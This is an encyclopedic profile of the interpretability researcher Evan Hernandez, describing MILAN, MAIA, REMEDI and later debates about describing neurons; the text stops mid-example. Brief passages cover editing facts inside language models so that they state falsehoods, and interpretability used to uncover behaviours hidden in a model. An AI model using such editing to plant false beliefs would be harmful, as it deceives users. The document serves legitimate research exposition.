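# Evan Hernandez: interpretability research at MIT and later career

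## Education, collaborators and the argument of his doctoral thesis

Evan Hernandez is a computer scientist whose research concerns interpretability, the study of how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. He received his PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024, under Jacob Andreas. Some of his papers from those years present methods for describing individual parts of a vision model in plain English, and others present methods for reading or changing the facts a language model holds about a person or thing. In his doctoral thesis, he proposed that models should take over much of the work of interpreting other models. He has since joined OpenEvidence, a medical information company.

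The main dates of his career so far:

- **June 2018:** a paper on program synthesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he took a BS in computer science and mathematics
- **Between Wisconsin and MIT:** software engineer at Google
- **2019:** start of the PhD at MIT
- **February 2022:** MIT master's thesis
- **May 2024:** doctoral thesis, followed by the move to OpenEvidence

### Wisconsin and Google

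Hernandez held a Chancellor's Scholarship at Wisconsin, according to Underline's *Evan Hernandez*, a conference speaker's biography from his third year at MIT. *Program Synthesis from Visual Specification* (Hernandez, Vartanian and Zhu, 2018), which does not involve neural networks, takes up a problem from programming lessons. A student sketches a shape and has a half-finished or faulty program meant to draw it, and the computer has to complete the program. The programs have three instructions: move forward, turn by a multiple of 30 degrees, and repeat a block two to five times.

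The three scored each candidate program by the Hausdorff distance between the points it draws, X, and the points of the student's sketch, Y:

$$H(X,Y)=\max\{g(X,Y),\,g(Y,X)\},\qquad g(A,B)=\max_{a\in A}\,\min_{b\in B}\,\lVert a-b\rVert$$

Here g(A, B) is the distance from B to the point of A farthest from it. The score is the largest distance from any point on either drawing to the other drawing. The task is then to find the program with the lowest score within six edits of what the student already has.

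They compared two ways of searching. Exhaustive search tries every program one edit away, then every program two edits away, and so on. Random sampling draws edits at random, with probabilities estimated from how people edit, and its better version also favours the blocks that the user added last. To test them, 11 volunteers drew shapes and wrote 23 programs to match. The researchers then deleted the last few edits of each program and had the algorithms fill them in. With one edit missing, exhaustive search recovered the volunteer's program every time unless a better-fitting one lay nearby, while random sampling recovered it 63% of the time. With more edits missing, sampling did better, because exhaustive search reached its limit of 50,000 programs before it had tried enough edits. Sampling was also faster, with the better version averaging about six minutes and exhaustive search nearly ten.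 Six minutes is still a long wait for a pupil, and 23 programs is a very small test.

In one case, a volunteer had drawn a straight line inside a square, but one of the searches wrongly returned a bent line because the bend brought the points closer together. The score was a proxy for what the volunteer meant, but here a line the volunteer didn't intend scored better.

At Google, Hernandez worked on Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and on ChromiumOS, its operating-system counterpart.

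### Neurons, representations and language models

A neural network is a long, layered calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. Training sets its constants by trial and correction, without a programmer choosing them. A neuron is one unit of the network, and for each input it outputs a single number, its activation. Some neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass only when animals are nearby.

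A representation is the whole list of numbers that a neural network holds for an input, such as a word or an image region, at some stage of its calculation. It often carries information that the input does not state. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) gives two examples. In most language models, the representation of the word "banana" encodes the fact that bananas are fruits. The representation of a sentence about pouring out a bottle encodes the fact that the bottle is now empty.

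The language models in Hernandez's work are transformers, the type of network behind the GPT family. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates the probability of each token given those before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists using those of earlier tokens. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's output. When a prompt mentions Anita, everything the model "knows" about her has to pass through these lists or the weights that transform them, so a researcher might hope to find a fact there and change it.

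Studying a model's internals is useful in practice because a model can reach good answers for bad reasons. An image classifier, for example, may rely on text that happens to appear in its training images, then fail when the text changes. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes auditing for safety and bias as the main use of such research, and a better science of intelligence as a further hope.

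### Andreas's group and the collaborators

CSAIL is MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Andreas joined the MIT faculty in 2019, after a PhD at Berkeley, and leads the Language and Intelligence Group there. MIT CSAIL's *Jacob Andreas* lists three themes for the group: building models that learn language in more human-like ways, using language to teach machines, and using language to explain them. Andreas lists Hernandez as a PhD student from 2019 to 2024, which makes Hernandez one of the group's first students.

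In February 2020, Hernandez's main topic was grounded language learning, which ties words to things a system can perceive or do, and he was also interested in dialogue systems and the interpretability of language models, according to MIT CSAIL's *Evan Hernandez*. A Lemelson Presidential Fellowship from MIT supported him. By his third year, interpretability had become his main interest, and he was using language to probe what networks represent. This suited the group, since one of its standing questions, according to MIT CSAIL's *Language & Intelligence at MIT*, was how far the strategies that networks discover match "abstractions that we already have names for".

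Hernandez's master's thesis of February 2022, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, came out of this turn. It presents MILAN, a method that writes a description of each neuron in a vision model, and shares its title and most of its abstract with the conference paper of the same year. In the thesis, Hernandez (2022) reports finding neurons sensitive to "protected categories like race and gender" in models whose training data was meant to hide them. For the same audit, the paper reports neurons sensitive to human faces, a narrower claim that is easier to check.

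Antonio Torralba and David Bau were among the three people outside the group's core who shaped the work on vision. Torralba is an MIT professor who studies computer vision and human visual perception. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's page *Antonio Torralba* describes an interest in systems that perceive the world as people do. Bau spent two decades in industry, including at Microsoft and Google, before doing his PhD under Torralba from 2015 to 2021. He now teaches at Northeastern University and directs a national facility for research on how very large models work internally.

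Bau's early work with Torralba and others matters most here. They built Network Dissection, which measures how well the units of a vision network match concepts that people recognise, and found that individual units are much more interpretable than random mixtures of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, 2017) presents this finding as contrary to the prevailing wisdom. Without this finding, there would be little point in describing neurons one at a time.

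Sarah Schwettmann earned her PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, where she worked with Torralba and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. She later co-founded the nonprofit Transluce and is its chief scientist, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. She and Hernandez co-wrote three papers. The table is based on the author lists in MIT CSAIL's *Papers*, the group's bibliography.

| Year | Subject | Andreas | Torralba | Bau | Schwettmann |
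|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Geometry of word representations | yes | | | |
| 2021 | Naming visual concepts inside image generators | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2022 | Describing neurons in words (MILAN) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2024 | An agent that runs experiments on models (MAIA) | yes | yes | | yes |
| 2024 | Linear relations in language models | yes | | yes | |
| 2024 (preprint 2023) | Editing facts in language models (REMEDI) | yes | | | |

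Torralba and Schwettmann appear only on the work about vision. Bau appears on both sides, and Andreas on everything.

### Models that interpret models

Hernandez's doctoral thesis, *Automated Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (2024), starts from the need to audit, debug and test the machine-learning models that companies are putting into products. Interpretability research should provide the means to do this, but Hernandez argues that it has traditionally relied on experiments led by people or on "human priors about what the model has learned".

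Experiments led by people are slow. Rising Stars in EECS's *Sarah Schwettmann* describes how the researcher has to make the question precise, form hypotheses, design a dataset to test them, and then refine and repeat, all for one answer about one model. Human priors are quicker to use but limit what researchers can find. Network Dissection and its successors matched neurons against a fixed list of concepts that researchers had drawn up in advance. If the list has "grass" and "cow" but not "grass near animals", a neuron that responds to grass near animals will get a poorer label or none.

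Hernandez proposes handing interpretability work to machine-learning models. He expects that researchers could then analyse a model far more completely, because no person would have to look at every step, and that the methods would improve as the models carrying them out improve. The second gain is more ambitious, since it would let interpretability keep pace with the models it studies.

He gives three examples. MILAN uses a captioning model to label the features of other models. REMEDI changes a model's internal representations to predict and correct its errors. The work on linear relations builds an approximation of the model to find simple internal circuits, which are small parts of the calculation that each do one identifiable job.

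They do not support the argument equally. MILAN fits it well, because a stronger captioning model could plausibly write better labels. The thing that does the work in REMEDI is much humbler. It computes a new representation of an entity from the old one and from the representation of a stated attribute, as

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

where training chooses the matrix W and the vector b. A linear formula of this kind does not become a better explainer because someone releases a stronger model next year. A stronger model might hold its facts in a tidier form and so be easier to edit, but that would be luck with the subject of the study and no merit of the explainer. The same goes for linear approximations of relations. Both methods automate work that people would otherwise do by hand, which is the thesis's first gain. They are weak evidence for the second.

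### When to trust the explainer

When one model explains another, the explanation is also a model's output, so the reasons for auditing the first model apply to the second. What would have to be true of the second model for its explanations to be trustworthy?

MILAN learned from people's descriptions of neurons in seven vision networks, and it is useful only if it can also describe neurons in other networks accurately. It often can, but with unfamiliar concepts it called brass instruments noodle dishes, used vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the region that had activated the neuron. These descriptions are all in fluent English, so the wording doesn't reveal the errors. Anyone looking at the pictures would notice the noodle mistake at once, but automation is meant to spare people from having to look.

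Agreement with people is not enough to show that MILAN is reliable either. Hernandez and colleagues compared its descriptions with human ones, but they call this a sanity check, not direct evidence of reliability. They are right to be careful, because the human annotators and the captioning model both look at the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly, and those regions do not fully characterise what the neuron does in the network. If the regions are misleading, the annotators and the model can make the same mistake and still agree closely. As with the bent line in the 2018 paper, agreement is a convenient substitute for the thing that matters.

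The hardest condition is causal. An explanation of a model's behaviour must correctly predict how that behaviour changes when the part of the model it describes is changed. An explainer may correctly report that a language model's representation of Anita encodes the fact that she is a lawyer, but the model may still write that she is a nurse. Hernandez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information that doesn't influence the text that follows, so they trained REMEDI on the effect of its changes on the output, not just on whether it could detect a fact.

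A description such as "grass near animals" yields predictions that anyone can test without trusting the captioning model, by showing the network new pictures of grass, with and without animals, and reading off the activations. This makes it less worrying to use one opaque model to explain another. The thesis's proposal works as long as checking an explanation continues to take much less work than finding it. It is less clear that this will hold for larger claims, about how a model weighs evidence or why it refuses a request, because it is harder to say which experiment would settle them.

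The natural next step is to automate the checking too. Schwettmann's agents, language models with tools for running experiments, write hypotheses about another model as code and revise them after testing it on inputs for which the hypotheses give different predictions. By January 2026 others had proposed going further. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes an agent that takes a person's correction in plain language, looks for the components responsible for the error, tries several edits in parallel, and makes the best one permanent. It chooses among the edits by running benchmarks that predict their side effects, which tests the edited model rather than relying on the agent's opinion. But a benchmark catches only the damage that somebody thought to measure, so the choice of edit still depends on the human priors that Hernandez wanted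 to leave behind.

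## Describing neurons in words: MILAN and its successors

Before he described neurons, Hernandez worked on naming the changes an image generator can make to a picture. The generator turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Shifting the vector in certain directions changes the image in ways people recognise, such as lighting the lamps in a bedroom. Earlier researchers had mostly searched for directions that matched concepts they had picked in advance. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) produced the directions first and then asked people what they saw.

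A random direction tends to change everything in the picture at once, so they looked for 1,280 directions that disturbed a chosen layer of the generator as little as possible. They applied each one to a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and an outdoor market, and online workers wrote 5,120 descriptions of what had changed. To get from whole descriptions to single words, the team assumed that directions add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". A regression then finds a direction e for every word by making this total as small as possible:

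$$\sum_i \Big\lVert d_i-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{words}(i)} e_j\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j \lVert e_j\rVert^2$$

Here dᵢ is the direction that description i refers to, and the inner sum adds the directions of the words in that description. The constant λ keeps the word directions from growing too large. Schwettmann and colleagues admit that the assumption is crude, since "red" means different colours in red hair and red brick. But they found that the word directions carried over to other kinds of scene and could be combined.

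People still had to write every description. MILAN, the method in Hernandez's 2022 paper, hands that job to a model.

### How MILAN chooses a description

In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez described the aim as a system that practitioners could give a model to and that would "tell them everything it knows about that model", neuron by neuron. He wanted people to find out whether their model had learned something they "would not have expected it to know".

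MILAN starts from a neuron's exemplars, the image regions where the neuron is most active. Hernandez and colleagues took the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly and masked everything outside the regions where the activation was in its top 1%. They did this for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks, including image classifiers and image generators. Three online workers then wrote descriptions of what the regions in each set of exemplars had in common. The researchers trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person shown the exemplars E would write the description d, and a small language model estimates p(d), the overall probability of that description across neurons.

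The best description is the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

When the weight λ is 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplars, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the exemplars are known. Subtracting log p(d) penalises labels that would suit almost any neuron. Hernandez told MIT News that many neurons in an image classifier detect dogs, so the label "dog" may be accurate but not very informative. He would prefer "the left side of ears on German shepherds".

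An invented example shows how much depends on the weight. Suppose the two models gave these probabilities (the scores use natural logarithms):

| Description | $p(d\mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| "left ears of German shepherds" | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 3.69 | −2.39 |

At weight 1, the specific label scores much higher than "dog", because the exemplars make it 40 times more likely and make "dog" only twice as likely. At weight 0.2, "dog" scores higher. With these numbers, the specific label scores higher only when the weight is above about 0.43.

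Hernandez and colleagues weighted the penalty at 0.2 in all their experiments. At full weight, it also falls on common words such as "the", and the descriptions stop reading like English. They applied the formula only to the 50 most likely captions their search found, so a precise label never gets a score if the captioning model assigns it a low probability. Most of the specificity therefore has to come from the captioning model, which learned from people's descriptions of small regions rather than whole photographs.

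### Agreement with people

To test whether MILAN could label networks it had not learned from, the team held out one network at a time, trained on the rest, and compared MILAN's descriptions with ones people had written. They scored the match with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning. They compared MILAN with three other methods: Network Dissection, which picks one concept from a list; Compositional Explanations, which joins listed concepts with logical connectives; and MILAN's captioning model without the penalty on common descriptions.

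| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, trained on objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, trained on scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The comparison slightly favors MILAN, since a sentence resembles another sentence more than a single word or a formula does. Captioning alone is the fairest baseline, and MILAN's gain over it ranges from 0.01 to 0.08. People's descriptions do not agree closely either, so a score of 0.38 is better than it looks. In the 2021 study, different workers describing the same change to an image reached about 0.39 on a version of the same measure.

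Agreement fell when MILAN was tested on different kinds of networks from those it was trained on. It was 0.28 after training on AlexNet and testing on ResNet, and 0.27 after training on image generators and testing on classifiers. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on testing textual explanations of neurons, identifies the need for a hand-labelled dataset as MILAN's main limitation. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average of 0.382 on MILAN's dataset, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

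### Three uses

Hernandez and colleagues put more emphasis on whether the descriptions were useful. They had MILAN describe every neuron in a ResNet image classifier, sorted the neurons by a feature of the wording, and deleted them 2% at a time while measuring accuracy. Deleting neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy much faster than deleting neurons at random. Neurons whose descriptions joined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", mattered less than average. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to test these groups without the descriptions, and the deletions show that a description's wording is related to how much the neuron contributes to accuracy.

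The researchers then audited 12 classifiers trained on images with blurred human faces. They picked out candidate face neurons whose MILAN descriptions included words such as "nose" and "eyes", then checked them visually. They counted 142 face neurons, only a third fewer than the 213 in the same kinds of network trained on ordinary images. Some of the remaining neurons seemed to prefer female faces or Asian faces. Hernandez called this surprising because the models had been trained without visible human faces, yet "all kinds of facial processing happens inside them". Animal faces may partly explain this, since the training images presumably still contained many of them. Either way, someone who blurs faces to keep a model from responding to them has to check the model as well as the data.

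In the last experiment, the team used MILAN to repair a classifier. They trained it on ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the training images. On test images with random, usually wrong names, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN identified 300 text-related neurons among the 1,024 examined. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons chosen from the full set by the same ranking raised it by less than one point. But the researchers had used the misleading test images to decide when to stop deleting. When they didn't use those images, the gain was 3.1 points, a bit more than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

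Andreas told MIT News that the ultimate test of such a technique is whether it helps people decide when and how to deploy an AI system, and that the field was "still a long way off from being able to do that" in general. MILAN came closest to this in the text experiment, which used a fault the researchers had planted themselves.

### MAIA: from captions to experiments

MILAN generates a phrase describing a neuron from a single pass over its exemplars and does not check the result. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that can test the descriptions it proposes. Tamar Rott Shaham, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Schwettmann led the work, and Hernandez was a co-author.

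MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. It writes short programs that call tools to fetch a neuron's 15 strongest exemplars, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's activation on any image. If the exemplars suggest bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing them, replace the tie with a plain shirt, and check whether the activation drops. It then revises its guess and tries again. Unlike MILAN, it doesn't need a dataset of human descriptions.

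The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. Human experts described a quarter of these neurons with the same tools. For every neuron, a language model turned each method's label into seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. The researchers pooled all 42 prompts. Another language model, given one label at a time, picked the prompts that should activate the neuron most and least, and the researchers generated those images and measured the activations. Pooling the prompts exposes incomplete labels, because if a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a picture of a dog may be among the images predicted to activate it least. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and often as well as the experts' labels.

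The correct description of a real neuron is unknown, so the team also built 85 artificial neurons to written specifications, such as "trains or instruments" or "a dog, but only with a leash". Human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the specification than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than the experts' in 53%.

The most telling result comes from a dog-breed classifier that had learned to rely on backgrounds. From 50 informative neurons, MAIA chose 22 that seemed to follow the breed itself, and a simple classifier using only these was right 83.7% of the time on new backgrounds. The original model reached 73.1%, and neurons chosen from MILAN's descriptions reached 78.6%. When GPT-4V described the exemplars without running experiments, the result was 69.0%, below the original model, so the gain came from the experiments rather than from better captioning. However, 22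 neurons selected with ordinary statistics, using a small set of images that paired breeds and backgrounds evenly, reached 86.5%, so MAIA is most useful when such images are unavailable.

Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL the goal was "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". The 2024 system fell short of that. It sometimes looked only for evidence that fitted its first guess or drew conclusions from a few images, and the image editor could fail to remove an object as instructed. In an earlier test, agents that explored artificial functions failed to describe almost half of them accurately, according to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*. Still, researchers kept using the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's interface for newer models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) has a MAIA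 agent label visual concepts.

### Every neuron in a language model

In 2023, OpenAI researchers extended the idea to text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how they had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. Another model then read each explanation and predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Scores were mostly low, and they got worse as the model under study grew, according to *Automated Interpretability*, notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024) for a class in Bau's group.

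Choi, Huang and colleagues did much better in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (October 2024), a paper from Transluce, the nonprofit that Schwettmann co-founded. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. (Each transformer layer has an MLP, which consists of neurons, and an attention part, which moves information between words.) For each neuron, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote 25 candidate descriptions of the strongest exemplars, and a grading model chose the best. They described each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately.

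Hernandez is not an author of the report. It cites MILAN, REMEDI and MAIA and thanks Andreas for comments, but its procedure builds on OpenAI's. Like MILAN, the procedure uses exemplars and open-ended descriptions in plain language.

The descriptions cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. The human expert in the study took 3.6 minutes per neuron and would have needed more than thirteen years of full-time work to describe the whole model. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The comparison somewhat favored the machine, because it had 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert had about three, and because the grader had been trained on machine-written descriptions. A grader without that training still scored the automatic descriptions higher, at 0.38 to the expert's 0.34, but both scores were much lower, which shows how heavily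 they depend on the grader.

### The trouble with grading

A poor explanation can also score highly. Atkinson and Feucht repeat earlier critics' complaints that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague and that predicting when a neuron is active does not establish what it does for the model.

Comparing an agent's findings with those of human researchers also has problems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including Andreas, Torralba and Rott Shaham, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models that experts had already explained in six published analyses. These were mostly attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, so the results bear only indirectly on vision neurons. The agent seemed to do well, but so did the same model when it read a fixed batch of results in one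 pass. This differs from MAIA's result with the dog breeds and suggests that the value of letting an agent experiment depends on the task.

Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. One published analysis had labelled a head as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended mainly to that word only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised one of the analyses and could list the heads and what each did without running any experiments. When the researchers mixed noise into the experimental results, Claude's performance dropped sharply only once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. Claude was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but a correct answer was weak evidence that it had worked out the answer itself.

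Their proposed alternative doesn't need experts. It swaps the weights of two heads, which should leave the model's output almost unchanged if the heads do the same job. The experts' groupings of heads scored higher than the agent's average in all five analyses where they tried it, and the agent's groupings scored higher than random ones. The test can show that two heads belong together, but not whether the English description of them is right.

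### Is a neuron the right thing to describe?

These methods assume that what a neuron does can be described. When MILAN produced "noodle dishes" for brass instruments, a person looking at the same neuron had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". No short phrase could have described that neuron well, so the captioning model was only partly responsible for the error.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Turner, Wu and Batson still started from this explanation in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Researchers who accept it usually train a second network to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner features,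 and describe those features.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped produce the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts positive and negative activations separately, as Transluce did. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

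If he is right, MILAN's focus on individual neurons looks much better than it did for several years. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then published a technical companion from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which they argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word to keep their predictions nearly the same. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest, so an explanation of one predicted word gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

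In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic. Transluce's description of it doesn't mention John, because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons that seemed to have several meanings may have only one when described by their effect on the output, which MILAN and Transluce didn't describe.

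Interest in complete catalogues has nonetheless cooled. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, built from interpretable components. It now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is close to the test Andreas set in 2022, and researchers have begun to apply it to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons partly by their automatic descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering what a model writes, and they helped an auditor find behaviours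 that researchers had hidden in a model.

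## Reading and editing facts inside language models

A year before MILAN, Hernandez found information in language models that does not correspond to individual neurons. Hernandez and Andreas (2021) studied ELMo and BERT in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. These early language models represent each word as a list of 1,024 or 768 numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. They wanted to know how small a subspace, or flat slice of that space, is enough to recover a word's grammar.

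For each number of dimensions d, they trained a projection onto d dimensions together with a probe, a small network that predicts a grammatical label from the projected numbers. They took the smallest d at which the probe came within five percentage points of its best accuracy. Four to ten dimensions were enough to pick a word's part of speech from 45 tags. When they gave words arbitrary tags instead, the probes usually needed 128 dimensions or more. But when the probe had to use whole neurons, they could drop only about a third of BERT's 768 before accuracy on parts of speech fell noticeably. A more thorough search might have found a smaller set of neurons that was enough.

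To check whether BERT uses such subspaces, they removed some from its last layer and measured its predictions. In "The author that the senators hurt is okay", for example, they hid "author" and compared the probabilities of "author" and "authors". Removing the four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun, less than 1% of the representation, made BERT worse at choosing the right form of the noun but hardly affected its choice of verb. Removing the three dimensions for verbs had the opposite effect. Without the noun dimensions, BERT still gave nouns 82% of the probability in the gap, compared with 85% with them. However, purely linear probes did slightly worse in the same subspaces, so the grammatical information in them is not entirely linear.

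### REMEDI: adding a stated fact to an entity

Hernandez introduced REMEDI, short for "representation mediation", two years later in a paper with Belinda Li and Andreas, first titled *Measuring and Manipulating Knowledge Representations in Language Models*. To make a model treat John as an oboist, REMEDI runs a sentence containing "plays the oboe" through the model and averages the representations of those words into a vector, h_attr. A linear formula with a matrix W and a vector b then uses h_attr to change the representation of "John" at one layer to a new one, z. The model continues from z with its own weights unchanged. Given "John went to work at", it should now favour the continuation "the concert hall".

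Training makes this total as small as possible:

$$-\log p(\text{target}\mid z)+\lambda_1\log p(\text{old answer}\mid z)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{edited}_i\,\|\,\text{original}_i)$$

The first term makes the desired continuation more likely, and the second makes the model's previous answer less likely. The third penalises any change the edit causes in the model's predictions for the words between the entity and the target. Without this term, the edit could make the model write "the concert hall" everywhere.

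Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on 5,000 examples per task, mainly for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In one task, the model read a sentence from a person's biography and ranked 28 occupations. The table gives the share of people whose true occupation the model ranked first. In the last two columns, the prompt contained only the person's first name, so any biographical information had to come through REMEDI's vector.

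| Model | Biography in prompt | Same, with REMEDI | Name only | Same, with REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8% | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13b | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

REMEDI could therefore replace a prompt in all three models, but it worked substantially better than a prompt only in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that most of their example prompts already worked in GPT-4 without editing, though they expected subtler failures of the same kind to persist.

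### Editing the representation or the weights

Most editing methods at the time changed a model's weights. ROME, which Bau helped develop, finds the part of the network that stores a fact and makes a small change to its weight matrix. The change applies to every later prompt and can spill over to similar entities. REMEDI's change lasts for only one run and affects only one mention of one entity. REMEDI can also help when a model has ignored information in the prompt, a problem that editing stored facts does not address.

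Hernandez and colleagues compared the two on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements such as "Megan Rapinoe plays tennis". Their main baseline put the new statement at the start of the prompt.

| Method | New fact more likely than old | Similar entities unchanged | Text fits the new fact | Entity still resembles itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
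| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI has a perfect score for similar entities because, by design, text about another entity never passes through the edit. In the last column, it has the lowest score of the four. After an edit to make Leonhard Euler work on opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice, which at least fits the new occupation. After an edit to make Wiener schnitzel come from Japan, the model described an anime series.

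Some of these side effects are desirable. In another experiment, the researchers added features to ordinary nouns, such as "is made of metal" to "olive". The probability of related features, such as being shiny, rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when they put the new feature in the prompt instead.

The same vector can be used as a probe. REMEDI computes d = W h_attr + b for an attribute and takes its dot product with the entity's unedited representation. The dot product is larger when the two point in similar directions. If London Bridge's representation matches "located in Arizona" better than "located in London", REMEDI predicts that the model will get the location wrong. On a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its predictions for GPT-J scored 0.26 for background facts and 0.24 for facts in the prompt. An earlier kind of probe, trained to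 recognise true facts, scored 0.21 and 0.18, while a classifier trained directly on GPT-J's errors scored 0.93. For Llama-2-13b, REMEDI's scores fell to 0.19 and 0.07.

These results are weak for an error detector, especially one whose user must already know the right answer and supply a wrong one. They are more interesting scientifically because Hernandez and colleagues trained the vectors only to change what the model writes, yet the vectors still slightly matched what the model had already represented.

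### One linear function for each relation

REMEDI adds facts with a linear formula, but the model's later layers still have to decode them. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examines whether this decoding is also close to linear. Hernandez led the work with Arnab Sen Sharma of Northeastern University, and Bau was the senior author.

The fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). A model's early layers add facts about Davis to the subject's representation, and later layers have to pick out his instrument rather than, say, his birthplace. If s is the subject's representation at a middle layer and o is the last-layer representation from which the model predicts "trumpet", the layers in between compute a complicated function F, with o = F(s) for a given prompt.

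Seen closely enough, any smooth function looks straight. Let W be the matrix of derivatives of F at some subject s₀, which gives the rate at which each number in o changes with each number in s. Then for s near s₀:

$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0)=Ws+b,\qquad b=F(s_0)-Ws_0$$

As an invented example in two dimensions, take F(x, y) = (x², x + y) and s₀ = (1, 2). Here F(s₀) = (1, 3), and

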